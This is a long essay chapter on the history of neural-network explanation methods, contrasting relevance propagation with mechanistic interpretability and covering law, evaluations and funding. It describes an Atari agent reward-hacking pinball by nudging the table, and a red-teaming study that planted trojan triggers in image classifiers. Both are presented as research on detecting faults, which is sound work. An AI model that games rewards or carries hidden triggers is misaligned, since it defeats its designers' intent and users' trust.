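### The legal right to an explanation

A person who loses a job or a loan because of an automated decision needs to know what counted against them and whether they can challenge it, more than how the whole network works. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of April 2016 reflects this need. Its Recital 71 says that people subject to fully automated decisions should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves, and the GDPR's binding article on automated decisions does not mention such an explanation.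 Scholars have therefore disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to one.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* does give people a binding right to a clear account of what part an AI system played in an organisation's decision and what the decision was mainly based on. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains.

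The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date, because the European Union left the article unchanged when it amended the act in July 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment delayed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so people probably can't make much use of it before then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists this later date. Systems already on the market by that time generally remain outside the act unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

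Auditors need to know more than the person affected by a decision, because they must judge how a system will behave in general. In 2021 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the association of TÜV inspection companies and Fraunhofer HHI published *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, a white paper co-written by Samek on how to examine AI in safety-critical fields such as transport and medicine. An explanation of one decision gives an auditor only a sample of the system's behaviour, so a few good heatmaps would be weak grounds for approving it.

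European law has thus been closer to the Berlin group's question than to the mechanistic one. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives people a right to learn what algorithm a network implements. Even so, a heatmap alone would not meet the AI Act's requirement, because it can't show how an organisation used the system's output. Relevance propagation appeared in 2015, before either regulation, so the law can't have given the Berlin group its original goal. At most, it gave the researchers another reason to continue. In 2019, for example, Lapuschkin and colleagues mentioned the GDPR as a setting where their analysis might help establish trustworthiness, fairness and accountability.

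### Why Olah wanted a new term

Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to describe a goal and to reach people who had given up on the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce two of his 2024 social media posts about the term. In one, he distinguishes his work on circuits from saliency maps and recalls that, when he started OpenAI's interpretability team, he used the term for the goal of understanding how a network's weights "map to algorithms".

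In his 2023 talk, Olah explained this goal by comparing networks with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that a machine can run but people can hardly read. Training produces something like the binary file without any source code. Mechanistic researchers try to recover something like source code from the weights. Olah thought this might be harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but not impossible.

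The other motive was the poor reputation of saliency maps. Many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, were deeply sceptical of them, and critics were publishing tests that some of the maps failed. Shortly before Olah left, a senior colleague told him on a walk that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted people like this colleague to see that his work was quite different and to reconsider it. He had told a similar story in his 2023 talk, though without mentioning saliency maps.

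Olah wrote these posts several years after the events, so they may make his reasons sound tidier than they were. They still support the idea that he saw a real difference in goals, but they are much weaker evidence that the goals were incompatible, because a researcher who wants to avoid another method's bad reputation has reason to emphasise the differences. Olah was also still using attribution in 2018.

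### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best evidence that the two fields did not have incompatible goals is the Berlin group's search for hidden failures. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the name "Clever Hans" for classifiers that give the right answer for a bad reason. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was reacting to unintended cues from its questioners.

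They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Relevance propagation applies to both. Both classifiers had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horses, cars and trains. On some horse pictures, however, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's mostly highlighted a small tag in the lower left corner that named the source of the photograph.

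About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the problem before. Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures, which confirmed what the heatmaps had suggested. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for a horse became much weaker, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

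This was a causal test of the kind mechanistic researchers favour, except that it changed the input instead of an internal activation. The heatmap indicated what to change, and the experiment confirmed that it mattered.

### Sorting heatmaps by strategy

Finding the tag had required experts to study individual heatmaps, which is too slow for large collections. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups heatmaps automatically and leaves a person to interpret a few groups. It has four steps:

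1. Compute a relevance heatmap for every picture of interest.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the analysis and makes the statistics easier.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, a method that finds groups using the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
4. Look for large gaps between successive eigenvalues, which indicate clearly separate groups, and show those groups to a person.

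SpRAy sorts heatmaps instead of pictures to find out how a classifier reaches its answers. A classifier can label two pictures "horse" for entirely different reasons, and comparing the labels alone would not reveal the difference.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the relevance was on a horse and rider. In another, it was on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, the classifier relied on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. SpRAy separated these two groups because it treats similar reasons as different if they appear in different places, which is a limitation of the method.

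SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the more trustworthy of the two. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers padded the others around the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly a plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this fault.

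That discovery is stronger evidence for SpRAy than the horse tag, which the Berlin group had already found without it. It also shows that a person can have the right heatmaps and still miss the problem. But SpRAy can only group patterns that appear in the heatmaps of the pictures it receives, so it would miss a fault that none of those pictures triggers, and probably one that depends on how objects are arranged.

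### Networks that play Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied relevance propagation to networks that had learned to play Atari games by trial and error. In the pinball game, this kind of network scored better than people. Heatmaps made after long training showed relevance on a few high-scoring switches and none on the flippers, the levers a player normally uses to hit the ball.

The researchers then watched the games in which these heatmaps occurred. The network moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier. It then kept nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch and could score indefinitely. A real pinball machine stops the game when it detects strong movements, but in this program the network could nudge the table without triggering that penalty.

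The heatmaps showed that the flippers did not matter, but people discovered the trick by watching the game. A list of relevant pixels could not have described a strategy that unfolds over many moves, though the researchers could tell from it which games were worth watching.

In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, the group followed six training runs. They measured each object's relevance by dividing the average relevance of its pixels by the average for the whole screen. At first, relevance was concentrated on the ball, and the paddle became more relevant as the network learned to hit the ball. Later, relevance moved towards the corners, where the network had learned to dig a tunnel through the bricks, an efficient strategy that human players also use. The heatmaps showed how a skill developed during training, which mechanistic researchers also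 study.

### How close this was to a safety aim

AI safety researchers call behaviour like the pinball trick reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. They worry that a capable system might do this with serious consequences. Lapuschkin and colleagues were concerned with more ordinary failures, such as a horse classifier that stops working on photographs without tags. But they also wanted to find systems that perform well in tests for reasons that will not hold in use, and they warned that test accuracy and game scores could not identify such systems.

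Some mechanistic researchers had a more ambitious goal, however. In his 2023 talk, Olah said he would like to be able to state that a model "will never deliberately do X" in any situation. His best guess was that researchers would have to show that no feature in the network takes part in deliberately doing X. A single heatmap may be enough to expose a failure, but even many good heatmaps can't support Olah's claim, because the model could still fail on an input nobody has tried.

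This is the strongest reason to think that the two goals conflicted, or at least that safety researchers needed something relevance propagation could not offer. But it applies to guarantees, and Olah said the field was nowhere near able to give one. He was especially worried about superposition, because a rarely active feature could remain hidden among the others and cause unexpected behaviour. Until researchers solve that problem, mechanistic methods too can find particular failures but cannot show that none remain.

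Researchers who wanted to make AI safe did not necessarily turn to reverse-engineering either. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that members of the safety community have questioned the value of mechanistic interpretability. A researcher could share the community's worries about advanced AI and still prefer a less laborious way of finding suspicious behaviour.

### Explanations that question a model

In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Przemysław Biecek and Wojciech Samek (2024) make a different distinction, between explanations that serve people and their values, which they call "blue", and explanations that researchers use to examine a model, which they call "red". Red explanations help researchers find and fix a model's faults or learn something from a model that works well. Biecek and Samek argue that research on red explanations has received too little attention and that AI safety needs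 it.

Their distinction between blue and red does not match the division between the Berlin group and the safety community. An explanation for a rejected job applicant is blue, but the Clever Hans study and the analysis of circuits are both clearly red. Much of the pathology study is also red, despite its medical subject, because it used heatmaps to detect flaws in training data. The Berlin group later extended relevance propagation to concepts inside a network, which made its explanations more useful to researchers.

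The goals that Biecek and Samek describe as incompatible both belong to research on explainable AI. A user may want a short explanation that makes a decision understandable, while a researcher looking for faults needs to see the details that make the decision look suspicious. The Berlin group had worked toward both goals for years.

Samek, a co-inventor of relevance propagation, was therefore asking in 2024 for more of the kind of research that mechanistic researchers were already doing. The difference in goals explains why those researchers would not accept a heatmap as a finished result, but it is a poor reason for ignoring SpRAy, which could have helped them decide which of a network's behaviours to reverse-engineer first.

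## The dispute over whether heatmaps are faithful

Even a safety researcher who wanted to know which pixels mattered could justify ignoring relevance propagation by pointing out that it is a heatmap method, and that heatmap methods had failed basic tests of whether they reflect the network at all. This reasoning holds only if the tests were good and relevance propagation did badly on them. It can explain why the two fields developed apart only if the doubts arose before the separation.

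### Scrambling the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues published the best-known tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo did the work during a residency at Google, and most of the co-authors worked at Google Brain, where Olah's colleagues were very sceptical of saliency maps. The tests rely on the fact that a network stores what it has learned in its weights. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers and the heatmap stays the same, the heatmap can't have shown what the network learned.

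"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports two tests of heatmaps. The first randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 steps from the output layer down, and compared the heatmaps after each step with the originals. A variant randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. The second test trained smaller networks on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of those labels. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

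The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU on the backward pass, failed. Its heatmaps did not change however much of the network the researchers scrambled. They also looked much like the output of a classical edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture without using a network. Someone who sees a bird's outline in such a heatmap may conclude that the network has found the bird, when the outline comes from the photograph.

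Adebayo and colleagues did not test relevance propagation in these experiments. They mention it only to note that its basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input. They did test gradient times input, so their results apply indirectly to the basic rule, and those results are mixed. The bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the absolute values of the scores stayed correlated with the original ones. But when the comparison included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

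The bird stays visible because multiplying the gradients by the input reproduces the picture's shapes in the heatmap. In the two-input network from the background section, x1 is 2 and x2 is 1. If the gradients were random numbers, x1's score would still tend to be twice the size of x2's. Someone who looks only at the shapes can therefore misread a heatmap from the basic rule, although the signs of the scores depend on what the network learned.

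The 2018 experiments provide no evidence about the other relevance rules. Adebayo and colleagues called their paper a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Anyone who cited it against relevance propagation as a whole was applying the result to rules that nobody had yet tested this way.

### A proof about one family of rules

In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested relevance propagation. They worked at the Freie Universität Berlin, in the same city as the Berlin group, but were not members of it. They used a software package that Lapuschkin, Montavon and Samek had co-written, so their results are unlikely to be due to a faulty version of the method.

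Their main target was the z⁺ rule, which divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. In the small network, this rule makes h1 pass two thirds of its relevance to x1 and one third to x2. h2 passes everything to x1, because x2's contribution to it is negative. If the weights between the hidden neurons and the output change, x1 still gets between two thirds and all of the relevance, as long as at least one hidden neuron counts in favour of the output. x2 can therefore never receive more than x1. The basic rule has no such limit, because under it h2 passes 200 percent of its relevance to x1 and −100 percent to x2.

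Each further layer mixes patterns that are already similar and usually makes them more so. Sixt and colleagues proved that, apart from some special cases, a long product of matrices without negative entries converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The upper layers, which decide between a cat and a dog, can then change only the overall strength of the pixel heatmap, not its pattern.

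The experiments agreed with the proof. For one picture, the researchers asked the z⁺ rule to explain the class "Persian cat" and then "King Charles spaniel" in VGG-16. On maps scaled from 0 to 1, the measured difference was below 0.0004. They also started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and checked whether the results pointed in the same direction, using 200 images and five random vectors for each. A cosine similarity of 1 means that they did. The outcome depended heavily on the rule:

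| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | Did not converge |
| z⁺ rule | Among the fastest to converge, with a similarity above 0.999999 even in a network of six layers |
| αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) | Converged |
| αβ rule (α = 5, β = 4) | Converged less on VGG-16, but considerably on ResNet-50, a deeper classifier |
| Composite: basic rule near the output, αβ rule in the convolutional layers | Heatmaps changed only coarsely on VGG-16; still converged on ResNet-50 |

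The αβ rule, a variant from 2015, handles positive and negative contributions separately and becomes the z⁺ rule when α = 1 and β = 0. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) recounts that Kohlbrenner and others had recommended the composite as "best practice" for deep image networks. So relevance-propagation researchers already knew that some of their heatmaps hardly depended on the class. According to Sixt and colleagues, these researchers had proposed ways to reduce the problem without identifying its cause.

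This is much better evidence against relevance propagation than the 2018 tests, because a proof explains the failure and the experiments used the method's own rules. But it doesn't cover every version of the method. The basic rule passed, but Sixt and colleagues counted it as a gradient method, so their abstract lists relevance propagation among the methods whose explanations ignore later layers without mentioning the exception. Their main experiments also left out LRP-γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions but keeps the negative ones. The proof doesn't apply directly to LRP-γ, although LRP-γ becomes practically the same as the z⁺ rule when γ is very large.

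### The Berlin group's reply

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) answered in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Most of them had helped invent relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their arguments are mathematical and experimental, and others can check them.

They started from conflicting test results. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they ran a version of pixel-flipping that replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several relevance rules did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, whereas the randomisation tests had suggested nearly the opposite order.

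One explanation is the way researchers measure whether a heatmap has changed. They usually use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which depends on the covariance between two images. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to the minimum, and a method that produced them would score very well. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise. A gradient heatmap may therefore score well partly because it is noisy, and researchers can't tell from the score how much of the change came from the new weights.

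The other explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so any faithful heatmap should still show the lake as irrelevant. Binder and colleagues found this when they randomised the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth. They also randomised the weights of one layer near the output of ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers. The scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the old ones, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been wrong about that network.

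They also proved that strongly active neurons tend to keep their influence when the weights above them are random. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights.

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld, who were outside the Berlin group, had reached a related conclusion. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), they showed that the result of a randomisation test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test when they used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label.

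The reply makes a convincing case against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check, and they agree with Adebayo and colleagues that randomising the weights should affect the explanation. But they do not refute Sixt and colleagues' main finding, because the cat and dog heatmaps came from a single trained network with nothing randomised, and the proof about matrices does not use a similarity score.

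Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test creates unnatural pictures. The test can also reward methods that ignore the class they are supposed to explain. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, so a method can do well by marking whatever is most conspicuous. Guided backpropagation's high score suggests that this may have happened.

### Pictures with several objects

Researchers can get around that weakness by putting several classes into one picture. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, did this in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four photographs in a square, generated a heatmap for one of the classes, and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the photograph of that class. A method that spread its relevance evenly would score 25 percent.

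A network that looks at all four photographs may use more than one of them to score a class, for instance when two show dogs. For a stricter version, the researchers cut connections so that each class score could depend on only one photograph, which meant that any relevance assigned to the others was a mistake. They put the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class, and generated 2,000 heatmaps per method for each set-up.

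Relevance propagation could outperform every other method evaluated, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and the results were sensitive to the network's architecture. So the method can produce heatmaps that depend on the class being explained, but a user who picks the wrong rule may get one that doesn't. A rule chosen using pictures with known answers also may not work on another network.

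Adebayo had meanwhile tested relevance propagation directly. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and classified 97 percent of them correctly with no animal in the picture. An ideal heatmap would therefore put all its relevance on the background. On a scale where a random map scores almost zero, two versions of relevance propagation scored 0.65 and 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the gradient and 0.70 for the best of the 15 methods.

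Other parts of that study were less favourable. None of the methods clearly revealed which training pictures had wrong labels, and methods that pass back only positive relevance again ignored the upper layers. In a user test, 54 people were given heatmaps to help them judge networks, but they relied mainly on the networks' predictions. Relevance propagation was not among the three methods they saw. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier user study of relevance propagation, by Alqaraawi and others, in which heatmaps improved people's understanding of a classifier but did little to help them predict its answers on new pictures.

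The researchers knew about the sky and the bamboo in advance. Adebayo's later paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), found that such explanations work poorly when nobody suspects the flaw. This is a fair objection to inspecting heatmaps one by one, but it has less force against SpRAy, which these evaluations did not include and which had exposed the unsuspected blue padding in the aeroplane pictures.

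### Casper's planted triggers

The test that came most directly from the safety community was in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Casper, Li and colleagues planted trojans in image classifiers. A trojan is a fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. For example, a smiley emoji made the network label an image as a bullfrog, and a green star made it label a wallet as an orangutan.

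The researchers planted each patch trojan by adding a small patch to about one in every 3,000 training pictures and changing the label. The four patch trojans worked on 92 to 98 percent of the pictures they were meant for. Because the researchers knew exactly where each patch was, they could compare heatmaps with a correct answer, which is rare in this field.

They tested 16 attribution methods, including relevance propagation, from Captum, a widely used software library. They applied each method to 100 pictures with a trigger, using the networks ResNet50 and VGG19, and computed the correlation between each heatmap and the true outline of the patch. An edge detector served as the baseline.

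Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture one after another and records the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did better than it on average, though only modestly:

- Saliency, which uses the plain gradient
- Feature ablation
- Feature permutation
- LIME
- Shapley value sampling

Relevance propagation was not one of them.

The result is poor, but correlation with the whole patch is a strict measure. The patches were 64 pixels wide in pictures 224 pixels wide, so they covered about 8 percent of the area. A heatmap that marked only the smiley's eyes and mouth, a quarter of the patch, would show a person exactly what was wrong, but its correlation with the patch would be only about 0.48.

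The results also depended on the choice of measure. On the benchmark's website, Casper and colleagues report how far each heatmap was on average from the true outline. By that measure, most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but Casper found that all except one nearly always did worse than a blank map. He acknowledged that a heatmap can do worse than a blank one and still be informative. He and his colleagues likewise warn on the website that the results don't mean the methods "necessarily aren't useful".

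The paper mainly compares heatmaps with feature synthesis, which generates pictures that provoke a particular response from the network. Casper and colleagues showed such pictures to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the trigger out of eight options. With the best single method, people were right 47 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent for guessing. The researchers concluded that synthesis achieves more with less data, since it needs no pictures that contain the trigger. But nobody in the survey saw a heatmap. Heatmaps were scored on how well they matched the trigger's outline, and synthesis on how well it helped people identify the trigger, so the results are not directly comparable.

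Casper's other objection would apply even to perfect heatmaps. A heatmap explains an existing picture, so it can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the available pictures. A researcher who has pictures with the trigger could simply check how the network classifies them.

The point about missing triggers is correct, but it is harder to accept that looking at the data would do just as well. Nobody had noticed the problem with the copyright tags on the horse photographs until the Berlin group looked at heatmaps. Casper and colleagues write that attribution had previously succeeded in finding faults only in searches for misleading text. Their 70 references include neither the horse study nor any paper that introduced relevance propagation.

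### Which rule the benchmark used

Casper and colleagues do not name a relevance rule, but they write that they used the methods "off the shelf". According to the documentation for Captum's *LRP*, a layer without a specified rule gets a default for its type, but the documentation does not identify that default. If it was the basic rule with a stabilising term, the benchmark nearly tested gradient times input twice, because that method was also among the 16. The basic rule is a weak choice for a deep image network. According to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), it usually gives a noisy explanation when used in every layer.

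The small network shows how much the choice can matter. For inputs of 2 and 1 it outputs 5, and the basic rule gives relevances of 6 and −1. The γ rule, as *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) writes it apart from a small stabilising term, is:

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_i′ a_i′ (w_i′j + γ w_i′j⁺) ) R_j

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, so γ = 1 doubles the positive weights and leaves the negative ones alone. Both weights into the output are positive, which means that h1 and h2 keep their relevances of 3 and 2. The rest goes as follows:

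1. For h1, the contributions of x1 and x2 double to 4 and 2. Their shares of the relevance of 3 are still 2 and 1.
2. For h2, the contribution of x1 doubles to 4 while that of x2 stays at −1, for a total of 3. The shares are 4/3 and −1/3, so the relevance of 2 becomes about 2.67 for x1 and −0.67 for x2.
3. Adding up gives about 4.67 for x1 and 0.33 for x2.

The score for x2 is now positive, but setting x2 to zero lowers h1 to 2, raises h2 to 2, and raises the output from 5 to 6. The basic rule predicts this change exactly, while the γ rule gets its direction wrong.

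| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 6 | −1 |
| γ rule (γ = 1) | 4.67 | 0.33 |
| z⁺ rule | 4 | 1 |
| Fall in the output when this input alone is set to zero | 4 | −1 |

Each rule is accurate about a different question, so the basic rule is not the only faithful one. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 4. The z⁺ rule gives this value, while the basic rule overstates it by half. If x1 is already zero, setting x2 to zero as well lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x2 then contributes positively. Averaging each input's effect over both orders of removal gives the Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result among its contributors. They are 5 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the γ rule comes closest to them.

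The choice of rule also matters in larger networks. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares four rules on networks that process graphs, using artificial data with known answers. For clearly structured patterns, the γ rule and the basic rule with a stabiliser placed about 93 to 98 percent of the relevance on the right nodes. Both did consistently better than the αβ and z⁺ rules, even though the networks' accuracy was identical. When the signal was very sparse, none of the four rules worked reliably.

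A better choice of rules for image networks was available before Casper's test. The Berlin group's *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used the stabilised basic rule near the output, the γ rule in the middle and a special pixel rule near the input. Two years later, the Zennit toolkit offered a similar combination ready-made for PyTorch, the framework that Captum also uses. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), which describes Zennit, calls assigning the right rule to each layer the biggest challenge in using such methods.

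Rao and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that a composite would have done better on VGG19, but nobody has shown that it would have beaten the edge detector. The responsibility is shared, because Casper and colleagues reasonably tested what an ordinary user would get from a popular library, while the Berlin group had developed a method whose quality depended on expert choices. A result for one unnamed rule can't settle the value of the whole family of rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many reported failures of attribution to unstated choices of this kind.

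### Whether the doubts came first

Doubts about heatmaps in general arose early enough to influence the founders of mechanistic interpretability. Kindermans and colleagues' critique was circulating in 2017, and Adebayo and colleagues' tests followed in October 2018, the year Olah began to explain neurons from their weights. These doubts probably helped push the new field away from attribution, although Olah's interest in algorithms was a separate reason.

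The evidence about relevance propagation in particular came later. Sixt and colleagues released their paper in December 2019, three months before the first Circuits essay and well after the work behind that essay had begun. Casper's benchmark appeared in 2023, years after the two communities had separated. The benchmark may have discouraged newcomers from trying the method, but it can't have caused the original split.

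Safety researchers also didn't hold their own tools to the same standard. In the survey by Casper and colleagues, people looked at pictures generated to activate neurons inside the network, a technique Olah had helped develop. They identified the trigger 12 percent of the time with one version, no better than guessing, and 24 percent with another. Casper also criticised mechanistic research, but the field kept studying internal features, even after sparse autoencoders also did poorly on randomisation tests. Bad test results evidently did not make researchers give up an approach they otherwise believed in.

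Safety researchers mostly judged relevance propagation by the methods it was grouped with, as the one-sided references in Sharkey and colleagues' review suggest. A close reading of Sixt and colleagues would have given them good grounds to reject pixel heatmaps from the z⁺ rule and most versions of the αβ rule, but much weaker grounds to reject the basic rule or a composite with γ.

Their proof also implies that convergence affects the scores of hidden neurons near the output least, because it builds up as relevance passes through more layers. This matters more for reverse engineering than for heatmaps. Mechanistic researchers could have used those scores without drawing a heatmap, though they could not have learned from the experiments on image classifiers how well the rules would work on language models.

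## Public research money in Europe and philanthropic money for AI safety

Money might explain the separation without any quarrel over methods. German ministries paid for much of the early research on relevance propagation, while technology companies, and later philanthropists worried about advanced AI, paid for research on circuits. Researchers who depend on different funders may end up working on different questions, whatever they think of each other's tools. For this to explain why the two communities developed apart, four things would have to be true:

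1. The communities depended on different funders.
2. Those funders wanted different kinds of research.
3. Researchers chose their aims to suit the funders, instead of finding funders for aims they already had.
4. With other funding, the communities would have made more use of each other's work.

### Who paid for relevance propagation

The funding statement that Bach and colleagues published in 2015 goes through the six authors one by one:

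| Author | Source of money |
|---|---|
| Sebastian Bach | A project called PROSEC |
| Alexander Binder | German economics ministry |
| Grégoire Montavon | TU Berlin, as an employee |
| Frederick Klauschen | Human Frontier Science Program, an international fund for the life sciences |
| Klaus-Robert Müller | German economics ministry; German research ministry, through the Berlin Big Data Center; South Korea's Brain Korea 21 programme |
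| Wojciech Samek | German research ministry, through a project called Adaptive BCI |

Judging by their titles, none of the named projects was about explaining neural networks. BCI, for example, stands for brain-computer interface. The researchers seem to have developed relevance propagation with money they had raised for other purposes. They also state that the funders had no role in designing the study or deciding to publish it. Journals routinely print such statements, so this one is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the project titles.

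The researchers expected the method to have practical uses. Three of them had applied for a patent on pixel-wise heatmaps for bag-of-words classifiers, and the authors had filed a second application for relevance scores in neural networks. At the end of the paper, Bach and colleagues predicted that heatmaps would become important for discovering knowledge in science and industry. Commercial hopes may have influenced the group as much as ministry funding did. The patents didn't keep the method secret, and by 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues were pointing readers to public source code.

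The German research ministry was still funding relevance-propagation research ten years after the founding paper. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), the study that brought relevance rules to attribution patching, acknowledges the ministry's support for the BIFOLD institute. It also acknowledges that its first author, Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, received part of her support from MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research.

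Two funding statements can't show a research group's whole budget, and later grants may well have been more directly for work on explanations. European regulators' interest in explanations could have made such grants easier to win. But the ministries funded the 2015 paper before the GDPR, and neither statement lists the European Union as a funder.

### The terms of the 2021 call

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for research on AI alignment. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the call, defined alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems more capable than their designers still reliably pursue what those designers intended. Anyone inside or outside a university could apply by 10 January 2022, normally for up to $1 million over two years. Interpretability was one of four research directions, alongside measuring risks,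 improving human feedback and making AI truthful.

Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, wrote the interpretability section, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted on the Alignment Forum as *Interpretability*. He thus set the terms on which others could get money for mechanistic interpretability research.

Olah distinguished safety problems that developers anticipate from those that nobody has thought of. Testing can catch the anticipated ones. Programmers catch many of the others by reading the code, and he hoped that reverse engineering would let auditors do the same with neural networks. As evidence that this could work, he cited an analysis of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in which researchers had found neurons for religion, mental health, pregnancy and other sensitive attributes. One neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured".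 People who study bias in machine learning tend to concentrate on race and gender, so they might not have tested for most of these attributes.

The Berlin group could have made a strong case that it shared this motive. More than two years before the call, Lapuschkin and colleagues had reported that the horse classifier relied on copyright tags and the aeroplane classifier on blue padding, problems nobody had thought to test for. But Olah also listed six things he wanted from a project, and most concerned the kind of understanding it would produce.

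The table applies them to two imaginary proposals for relevance propagation. One would improve heatmaps of the kind the group was known for. The other would use relevance scores to find the hidden neurons responsible for some behaviour of an image classifier, then use their weights to work out what those neurons compute.

| What Olah wanted | Better heatmaps | Scoring neurons, then reading their weights |
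|---|---|---|
| Map the network's parameters to understandable algorithms | No: a heatmap divides up one output | Yes, if the researchers succeed in reading the weights |
| Preferably, understand a small part rigorously rather than the whole loosely | No: a heatmap shows little about any particular part | Yes |
| Be able to discover unexpected algorithms, without assuming what is there | Partly: SpRAy found the unsuspected padding, but that was a cue and not an algorithm | Yes, for algorithms that affect the chosen examples |
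| Work on standard, widely used networks | Yes, for image classifiers | Yes, for image classifiers |
| Offer a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding | No | Perhaps, as one tool among several |
| Plausibly scale to complete understanding, given enough human effort | No: the computation scales, but more heatmaps don't add up to an account of the algorithm | As uncertain as for other research on circuits |

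A heatmap proposal would have had the most trouble meeting the requirement to map parameters to algorithms. Researchers can score pixels without understanding any individual neuron, but Olah was asking for that understanding. Working with standard networks would not have been an obstacle, because in 2015 Bach and colleagues had already made heatmaps for an ImageNet classifier that other people had trained, without retraining it and on a modest processor.

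A proposal to score hidden neurons would have had a much better chance, because it would have addressed a weakness that Olah admitted. The largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered contained about 50,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Researchers had worked out only about 30 percent of the neurons in InceptionV1, the best-understood network. Olah hoped that someone would find a way to isolate the parts of a network that matter for safety, so that auditors could skip the rest. His hypothetical example was a group of neurons responsible for social reasoning that made up only 0.1 percent of a model.

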